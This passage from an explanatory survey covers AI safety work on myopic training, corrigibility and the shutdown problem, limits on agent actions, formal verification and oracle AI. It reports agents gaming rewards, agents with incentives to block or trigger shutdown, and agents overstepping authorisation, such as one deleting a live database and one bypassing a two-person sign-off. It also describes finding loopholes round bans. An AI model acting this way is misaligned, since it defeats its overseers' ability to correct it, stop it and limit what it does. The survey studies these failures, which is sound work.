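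This result depended on where the approval came from. In one variation, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the resulting loan decision as the approval. The coded summaries came back because they now improved the approval score. Overseers therefore have to judge whether a step looks sensible, not whether it leads to a good score. This rules out some shortcuts, such as using a prediction market, which could reward a trick that its traders had noticed and the overseer hadn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces a third experiment from the original work, also treats the design of approval as an open problem. In medicine, for instance, each test a system orders might be defensible even though the overall pattern is wasteful.

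MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that listed the expected answers to its tests. An agent also has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is, and a model that picked up long-term goals in earlier training could still pursue them. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and more capable agents may need smaller steps.

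The main drawback is that the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that looked like a blunder to top players. An overseer would have rated that move poorly, and MONA would probably never have learned it. The agent can still surpass its overseer, since judging a step is often easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each point on, an ideal version of MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert.

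Shah and colleagues are more positive about this design than about limiting effort in general, because it leaves the agent free to optimise within each step. Several of them also worked on MONA, so their support isn't independent. The language-model experiments had only two steps, but agents now work for hours. A person or model would have to judge very many steps without looking at the results. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most gaming. They suggested it for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

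## Can an agent be made to accept correction and shutdown?

Developers may discover only after deployment that an agent's objective was wrong or that a limit on it has failed. They then need to change the agent or switch it off, but most goals give an agent some reason to prevent that. An agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist correction, modification or shutdown by its principals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) also requires that the agent not deceive or manipulate its programmers, that it repair a broken shutdown switch or at least report it, and that it make sure any agents it builds are corrigible too.

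Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no reason to look for ways to resist correction. They reject adding a penalty for each kind of resistance because an agent that loses points for lying may still gain from leaving its programmers with a false belief. It would then have a reason to search for a way of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover.

To keep the problem manageable, they study only shutdown. The agent has an ordinary goal, and its programmers have a shutdown button. They ask for a utility function (the score the agent tries to maximise) that meets five requirements:

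1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Suppose an agent expects to score 10 if it keeps working. If shutting down would score 6, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down would score 14, it has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a shutdown score of exactly 10 avoids both problems, and that soon becomes wrong because the score the agent expects from continuing changes as it works.

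Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI system with explosives beside it and a person ready to set them off. A clever system would try to take control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent instead. Soares and colleagues examine a version that adjusts the value of shutdown automatically. Let *U<sub>N</sub>* be the ordinary goal, *U<sub>S</sub>* a goal that rewards shutting down properly, and *a* the agent's action before anyone decides whether to press the button. The agent's utility is then

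$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses}\\[4pt] U_S+\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press},a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press},a] & \text{if somebody presses}\end{cases}$$

After the shutdown button is pressed, the agent still scores highest by shutting down. But its average score is then the same as it would have expected without a press, so it won't give up even a little of its score to make a press more or less likely.

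Unfortunately, the compensation also covers damage that the agent does to its own off switch. Suppose it is writing control software for construction machines, and software that responds to the shutdown button takes slightly longer to write. With some illustrative numbers:

| Software | Score if nobody presses | Shutdown score before compensation | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
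| Machines obey the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses machines that nobody can stop, because doing so gains it one point whether or not anyone presses the button. This violates the fourth requirement.

The agent can also have a reason to press its own button. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects to score 5 if it just watches the toss. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the agent receives the same 10 as compensation on tails. It behaves as if pressing the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

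Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the problem with the machines, because the method depends on compensating the agent. They also note that shutdown itself is hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it suddenly stopped controlling all its machinery.

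An obedient agent can still do harm if nobody knows that they should press the shutdown button. *Human Control* (2023) therefore judges a solution by its expected value to the human. It also separates the agent's decision to obey from whether the system and its subagents have shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes a strict definition under which the agent must also ensure that people order a shutdown whenever continuing would be harmful in expectation, though an agent indifferent to shutdown has no reason to do so.

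### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has an incentive to consult people. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. An informed human would allow the good plan and stop the bad one:

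- Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to the human is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot keeps its off switch because the human's decision gives it useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this game never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and that it does better whenever it thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

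People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.8(1-e)(10)+0.2e(-20)=8-12e$$

This falls below 4 once *e* exceeds one third, and the robot then does better by ignoring the human. Sometimes we want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

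The robot also becomes less tolerant of mistakes as it grows more confident. With the same payoffs:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting immediately | Highest error rate at which it still defers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its plan gains nothing from asking a perfect human, and loses by asking one who makes mistakes. Designers could keep the robot artificially unsure, but that would make it less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions available. In their model, the human is also the robot's only source of information about the plan. If there were another source, the robot might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide.

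The uncertainty also has to cover the mistake the designers actually made. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know how. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal, so people's objections give it no reason to reconsider.

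*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) found that training data can also make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that the two can't be compared. Someone forced to choose might pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and the agent would mistake this for irrationality. In the example above, if this raised the robot's estimate of *e* to 40%, deferring would be worth only 3.2 and the robot would stop asking. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want agents to learn from preferences that leave some options unranked.

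### Why useful agents tend to care about the button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether the difficulty lies in these particular designs or is more general. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the opposite. He makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
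- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't mind moving probability between outcomes it considers equally good.
- It doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

The obvious solution is an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button, but a second theorem explains why such agents are rare. It assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly as good as each other. Suppose an agent can have a short or a long run and discovers between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it considers a short run exactly as good as a long one, adding a fact to either breaks the tie. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long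 one, the agent can therefore be neutral about at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

A third theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to interfere with the shutdown button, though they are also typically more useful. In Thornley's example, a useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, but the same agent would also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

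These results show which assumptions a solution might drop, without proving that no solution exists. An agent that doesn't think ahead or has no patience would be of little use, so Thornley looked for a more promising assumption to drop.

### No preference about how long to run

He chose completeness. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone might be unable to choose between a career in law and one in music, even after the law firm offers another £500 a year. If they had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra £500 would have made them choose law.

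Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent can prefer one ten-hour life to another, but has no preference between a ten-hour life and a five-hour one, no matter how much either is improved. Thornley defines an agent as having no preference between two lives if it chooses between them at random.

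Suppose an agent can spend some of its resources on making an early shutdown less likely:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Output if shut down early | Output otherwise | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Block the button | 10% | 2 | 9 | 8.3 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button because blocking gives it 8.3 and not blocking gives it 6.5. A POST agent compares only lives of the same length. Blocking the button makes both the short life and the long life worse by one unit, so the agent leaves the button alone. Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. It acts roughly as you might if you were certain that you couldn't change your chance of dying.

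The argument works even if the agent makes paperclips that nobody wants, so designers don't need to get the goal right. They also don't need to teach the agent what counts as resisting shutdown, which is complicated. For example, it's fine for the agent to avoid shutdown by doing good work but not by manipulating the user. However, the argument rules out only interference that sets back the agent's goal in some way. It also covers only shutdown, and Thornley sets aside other parts of corrigibility, such as repairing safety measures.

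Critics of incomplete preferences point out that a series of trades can leave such an agent paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might notice this and complete its preferences to avoid such losses. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but he thinks this matters little if developers can train agents to do it.

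To train this kind of agent, Thornley and his collaborators use a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent does the same task repeatedly and earns less if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified version with two runs, the agent earns 1 for a good first run. A good second run earns 1 if its length is different from the first and 0.5 if it is the same. Always choosing long runs therefore earns 1.5 in total. The agent can't remember its earlier choice, so it can't deliberately alternate, but tossing a coin each time to choose between long and short earns 1.75 on average.

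Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the method on simple agents in gridworlds. The agents learned to pursue their goal well within each length and to choose randomly between lengths. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to larger neural networks and to language models. They measured neutrality by entropy:

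$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_{l}\Pr(l)\log_2\Pr(l)$$

With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0.

The team also tested the language models in an unfamiliar situation where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. An online summary, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports that DReST training lowered the average probability of paying. For Qwen it fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and for Llama it went from 0.42 down to 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. This is a promising sign that the training carries over to new situations. But a POST agent should never pay to influence shutdown, and a model that pays with a probability of 0.30 is slightly more likely than not to do so at least once in two such choices.

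### Putting the shutdown order above the task

Benavoli and colleagues propose a different solution, a lexical ranking in which the agent compares options first by whether they obey shutdown instructions, and considers the task only to break ties. A large penalty for disobedience wouldn't be enough, because a task worth 1,001 points outweighs a penalty of 1,000. Obedience means stopping after "shut down" and continuing to work after "don't shut down". They show that this ranking solves the shutdown problem in their model, and suggest that a similar one could put a developer's standing instructions above a user's.

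Giving obedience strict priority can be a problem when the agent isn't sure it will manage to obey. If even a slightly higher chance of obeying outweighs any amount of useful work, the agent might spend all its time checking its off switch. Soares and colleagues gave a similar warning about agents that must preserve their shutdown behaviour at all costs. Designers could treat any chance of obeying above, say, 99.9% as good enough. The agent could then work on its task, but obedience would no longer have absolute priority.

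### Would a willingness to obey be enough?

Thorstad argues that designs like POST impose a high safety tax, meaning they make agents much less useful. Cullen and colleagues report that their DReST-trained networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm. But their measure compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length. Suppose a short run offers one coin, and pressing a button that delays shutdown makes 100 available. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always presses it and collects 100. Both get the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this problem.

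Thorstad thinks a simpler disposition may be enough. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that hasn't been asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also have a reason not to ignore the request. Thorstad's agent only has to care enough to avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, which doesn't require perfect alignment.

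Tests of current models provide some evidence that an agent can be made to accept shutdown. When Biyani and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions with software developers, four of the seven models always complied. But Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 18.2% of the requests that began "Stop now, please."

A preference for obeying requests only affects what an agent does after it receives one. Until then, the agent still achieves its goals better by staying on, so it has a reason to stop people from asking. A dog that always drops food on command might learn to eat where nobody can see it. Ranking obedience lexically above all other goals seems to leave the same gap, since the agent may still prefer to be told "don't shut down".

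Thorstad could answer that an agent that respects people's wishes wouldn't hide things from them either. But that requires a broad respect for people's wishes, and Thornley doubts that developers could confirm they had trained an agent to have it. An agent trained not to block its shutdown button might still mislead its operators, threaten them, build a decoy button or get another agent to help. Its aversion to blocking the button might also be too weak to resist an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad thinks this worry assumes that the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

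*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* partly answers whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in another. If every policy within ε of optimal shuts down within *N* steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so within *N* + 1 steps. The exception is a policy that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. The result requires a known reward function, so it doesn't rule out an agent that learned the wrong goal. For language models, the paper instead bounds how quickly the chance of shutting down can fall as the inputs change slightly.

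Some of the safety tax is also intentional. The neutral agent misses coins because it doesn't consistently extend its own run, and designers may not want an agent to make that decision. They can extend the run themselves when the work is worth it. The tax is harder to justify when an agent has to look after itself. For example, a neutral delivery robot might make no special effort to recharge its battery.

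Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to align an agent fully or to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thorstad's willingness to obey is close to that aversion, so both could fail for the same reasons. For a coding assistant that people can easily stop, a willingness to obey is probably enough, and a large safety tax would be hard to justify. The case for neutrality is stronger for an agent that could do irreversible harm before anyone thought to ask it to stop. But the language-model results suggest that DReST can't yet make an agent neutral enough to rely on.

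## Do limits on an agent's actions hold?

An agent that would obey an order to stop can still do damage before anyone gives the order. Developers therefore also restrict what it may do, usually without changing its objective. These limits differ mainly in what enforces them. For the agent with orders to paint every car pink, they might look like this, from weakest to strongest:

| Limit | Example | What enforces it | What it relies on |
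|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Only paint a car if its owner agrees" | The agent itself | The agent understanding the instruction and following it |
| Permission | The agent must ask before buying anything | Software that waits for the user's answer | The user noticing and refusing bad requests |
| Isolation | The agent has no internet access or bank account | The computer system around the agent | The system having no gaps |
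| Proof | An action goes ahead only if a program can verify that it follows the rules | A proof checker | The rules being complete and the model of the world being accurate |

The stronger limits depend less on the agent's good behaviour, but they require people to work out more in advance.

### Telling the agent what not to do

Users often limit agents through instructions because these take only a sentence to write, but agents don't always follow them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 reported failures of AI systems. In one, a founder had repeatedly told a coding agent from the software company Replit to make no changes, but it deleted the founder's live company database.

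*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave when only the user's instruction limits them. The researchers built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases of agents doing more than their users had authorised. They turned each case into a task, then created 242 more by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure. No task requires an unauthorised action, and the test environment never blocks one. In one task, the user asks why a program won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. One agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

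Four models each did all 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of scaffolding, for 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Both were at high effort with OpenAI's scaffolding. More reasoning made no reliable difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Scaffolding mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's scaffolding and 18.9% with Anthropic's.

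In matched pairs of tasks, agents took unauthorised actions more often under everyday pressures (23.5% of the time) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The rate was similar whether the action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy (17.9%) or not (20.8%).

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark's tasks around temptations already known to lead agents astray, so it gives little evidence of how often agents meet such temptations in ordinary work. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one therefore doesn't follow for ordinary work. On the other hand, the benchmark counts only the oversteps that the researchers listed in advance, and each run lasted at most five minutes. Agents that work for hours have more chances to go wrong.

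The agents could also send questions to a simulated user. They overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked a question before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, scaffolding, effort and type of task. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, but agents may also have asked mainly when the boundary was easy to see. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, because it always answered and always refused unauthorised proposals.

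### Asking the user

Real users are less consistent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven went beyond those goals, for example by reading private messages, buying an airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

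Some participants approved or refused each action. Others saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven that went too far. The rest set rules before the day began for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each type of action, they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask first, or could never act.

| | Approve every action | Model flags actions | Standing rules |
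|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Even people who saw every action let through about 40% of the excessive ones. Standing rules blocked fewer, partly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. That figure leaves out many of the people most opposed to an action, because they had often chosen "never". But this can't explain the whole difference, because even with the automatic refusals included, the group blocked only 40% of excessive actions, compared with about 60% for people who saw every action. Some of the difference could come from who was in the group, since Yan recruited extra people for it without random assignment.

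Some of these approvals were probably reasonable. Everyone who was asked under a standing rule let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and a user who is happy with that call hasn't lost control of the agent. It is more worrying that 17 of 23 let it read private messages. Decisions under the standing rules were also no closer to what people had said beforehand that they wanted than decisions under the model's flags.

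Enforcing a standing rule also requires software that can identify which actions the rule covers. Yan separately tested a model that sorts an agent's tools by their descriptions. Under a "never" rule, the model failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

Asking the user about more actions gives them more chances to catch a mistake, but it takes up their time and may make them pay less attention to each request. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found complaints about agents asking too rarely and too often. They used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and sorted the 6,623 examples into 23 categories. In 4.2% of the examples, the agent took a consequential action without asking, and in 1.2% it asked unnecessarily. In another 7.5%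 it did work outside the task, and in 13.0% it ignored an explicit instruction.

These figures don't show that asking too rarely is more common than asking too often, because people are presumably more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an annoying prompt. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and how often people reported a failure on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of those users had experienced it. These users considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice, which is a problem for any limit that relies on the user's attention.

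It makes sense for agents to ask users mainly about actions that would be hard or impossible to undo, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds to answer, and one action in 1,000 is a mistake. If a mistake takes an hour to fix, a user who catches every one saves an average of 3.6 seconds per prompt, less than the ten spent answering it. If a mistake destroys 40 hours of work, each prompt saves an average of 144 seconds, or 86 seconds if the user catches only 60% of mistakes.

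Somebody still has to identify those actions. The results from AuthorizationBench are a reason not to leave this entirely to the agent, since the agents overstepped about as often when the action was harmful as when it wasn't. Wang and colleagues also say that, with the software they use, practitioners often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the finished result.

### Keeping the agent isolated

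Developers can also run an agent on a computer with no internet connection, passwords or means of payment. This isolation works even if the agent ignores instructions and the user isn't paying attention, but people have to set it up properly and keep it in place. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on when Mythos 5 attacked real developers. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must sign off changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In July 2026, an OpenAI test affected systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although it was not supposed to reach them.

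A barrier also has to get stronger as the agent becomes more capable, because one that contains a poor programmer may not contain an expert at finding security flaws.

Complete isolation would also defeat the purpose of most agents. The painting agent can't buy paint without access to money, or arrange appointments without a way to contact people. Each connection the developers open can be used for harmful actions as well as useful ones. If they leave only a channel for text, the agent becomes a system that answers questions.

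### Finding another route to the same result

None of these limits changes the agent's objective, so a forbidden action may still be the best way to achieve it. Yudkowsky argued that a capable agent will then tend to find an action that is almost the same but technically allowed, which he called the "nearest unblocked strategy".

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it starts designing a new one. After they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay people to do so, and then to run advertisements for heroin. The programmers block that too, and it goes back to taking out the rubbish. Eventually it becomes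 capable enough to prevent further changes to its goal, and discovers that it could alter people's brains directly.

Each ban achieves little when many similar plans score almost as well. Suppose the heroin plan scores 100, fifty similar plans score between 95 and 99, and the best harmless plan scores 60. If the programmers ban heroin, the system switches to a plan that scores 99. It will choose the harmless plan only after they have thought of and banned all fifty alternatives.

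The argument depends on three conditions. The agent must be searching for a way to reach some result. It must have too many options for people to list, unlike in noughts and crosses, where no other square is equivalent to the centre. And the designers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess programmers can state it by defining checkmate, so they don't need a growing list of bans. All three conditions are likely to hold for a general agent with a flawed objective.

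In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano agreed that a system built to maximise something except for a list of bad methods "looks totally doomed." But he doubted that sensible developers would build one, and took the argument as a reason to avoid goals that someone must write down explicitly. Current language models only partly fit the description, because they can often infer the purpose of a ban. In the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, forbidding one specific exploit usually reduced gaming overall. The argument is stronger for agents trained intensively towards a measurable result.

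Arbital recommends a list of approved actions instead of a list of forbidden ones, so that anything the designers forgot is off limits. This works well if every action on the list is narrow. "Send an email" isn't narrow, because an agent that can email anyone can ask them to do almost anything. But limiting the list to narrow actions makes the agent less general.

### Proving that an action follows the rules

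A more precise version of the approved list describes the permitted actions in logic and has a program check each action before it happens. For example, an airline might allow a refund for a booking *b* only if the agent has already confirmed that the booking qualifies:

$$\text{refund}(b)\text{ at step }t\;\Rightarrow\;\text{confirmed}(b)\text{ at some step }s<t$$

*Soteria* (2026) presents a system in which a language model translates written policies, such as an airline's cancellation policy, into formal rules about the order in which the agent may use its tools. A monitor blocks any action that would break a rule, and a plan the system has already checked shows the agent how to continue. In tests, the agents never broke the formal rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best competing methods. So a strict limit doesn't have to make an agent less useful, at least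 when the work follows a written procedure.

The proof that such a gate keeps a system safe is short. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) gives one by induction:

1. The system starts in a safe state.
2. If the checker can show that an action follows the safety rules, the action goes ahead and the next state is safe.
3. If it can't, the gate blocks the action and the system stays in the same safe state.
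4. Every later state is therefore safe, however many actions the agent tries.

The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goals, but it assumes that the system has correctly translated the agent's intended action into logic. The paper acknowledges that this translation is still an open research problem. Step 3 also assumes that nothing happens while the agent waits. That is reasonable for a database but not for a car, which keeps moving when it receives no new command.

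*Containment Verification* (2026) adds that every effect the agent has on the outside world must pass through the gate. The paper's guarantee applies to a formal description of the software and leaves out timing and hardware behaviour, among other things. It also can't cover whether a message is truthful or manipulative, which is a serious gap for an agent that deals with people. The gate can check that an email goes to an approved address, but not whether the email will trick the recipient into doing what the agent isn't allowed to do.

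Checking a whole plan in advance is harder than checking one action at a time, because the checker must consider every situation that might arise. A system described by 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, found no study that had exhaustively checked plans for realistic long tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions.

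### Can anyone model a general agent's world?

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version in 2024, called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether a proposed action or plan meets the specification according to the world model.

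The guarantee can be a limit on risk. If *M* is the set of possibilities that the world model leaves open, the verifier might have to prove that

$$\max_{m\in M}\;\Pr{}_{m}(\text{specification violated}\mid\text{plan})\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

where ε is the highest risk that people will accept. The agent itself can be as capable and as hard to understand as you like, because the guarantee concerns only its plans.

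Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future. Any proof concerns a simplified model, and the real world may behave differently. The verifier would also need detailed data about the world's initial state. In Dickson's example, engineers had guarantees that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but these didn't prove that the craft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

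*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues that a model can be cautious without being exact. To prove that a machine won't overheat, for example, the model only has to establish that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. It doesn't need to predict the exact temperature or have complete data about the starting conditions. A monitor would also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simpler, safer controller if they didn't match.

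With that backup, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over after the next step or two, not that the agent will behave safely for a year. But small risks add up, as they do for a quantilizer. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, the daily risk would have to be limited to about 0.003%.

The reply is convincing for a machine with known physics and a safe fallback, such as a power plant that can shut down, but much less so for an agent that deals with people. Suppose the painting agent's world model can only narrow the chance that any given email causes serious harm to between 0 and 5%. With a limit of 1%, the verifier would have to block every email, and the agent could lose much of its usefulness even though every proof was correct. With a more precise model, the verifier would let some emails through, but the guarantee would then depend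 on the model being right about how people react.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* expects AI systems to help people build better models, faster and for more complex settings. There has been more progress so far on the proofs than on the models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ARIA had dropped plans to fund a team to build specialised AI for this work because he expected mainstream models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon.

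By May 2026, the programme had moved £18 million from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, also reported that an international consensus on making powerful AI act only through verified gates had become less likely in time. She expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

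The programme's first focus is cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids. Because a firewall is far easier to model than a society, this research is more likely in the near term to strengthen isolation than to guarantee that everything a general agent does is safe.

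## Is a general system safe if it only answers questions?

A useful agent affects the world in many ways, each of which may need its own limit, whereas a system that only answers questions affects the world only through its answers. It could know as much about medicine or power grids as any agent, but people would decide how to use that knowledge. In terms of the "pick two" conjecture, the system gives up agency to stay general.

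According to the wiki entry *Oracle AI*, Nick Bostrom was the first to use the term "oracle" for a system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling an oracle and finds that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

### Tools and agents

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) gives a more optimistic version of the idea. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought people who discussed oracles usually imagined an agent locked in a box. He preferred to think of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that would be served by tricking anyone into taking it.

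Karnofsky described an agent as a system that calculates which action would score highest and then carries it out, and a tool as one that does the same calculation but then explains the result to the user. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can build the tool.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that explaining the result is harder than it sounds. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a search through billions of positions. If a system proposed a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people might be unable to check its reasons. Programmers would then want it to choose plans and explanations that people understand, so it would have to predict how people would react to its words. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly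 die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky is right about Google Maps, which displays a route the same way whatever the driver is likely to do next. Yudkowsky's objection applies to systems that choose answers for their effect on the reader. Chat models are closer to these systems, because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers.

### How a forecast can cause what it predicts

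Even an oracle whose only goal is accuracy can steer events. Suppose it publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. A forecast of 2% would be correct if it kept customers calm and the bank then failed 2% of the time. But a forecast of 99% could also be correct, because customers would rush to withdraw their money and the bank would fail 99% of the time.

Forecasts are often scored by squared error, and a correct forecast of *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.0196 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. Training on these scores would therefore favour the alarming forecast, which ruins the bank.

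Useful warnings have the opposite problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because somebody acted on them. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would lose reward whenever people used its warning to prevent the predicted harm.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

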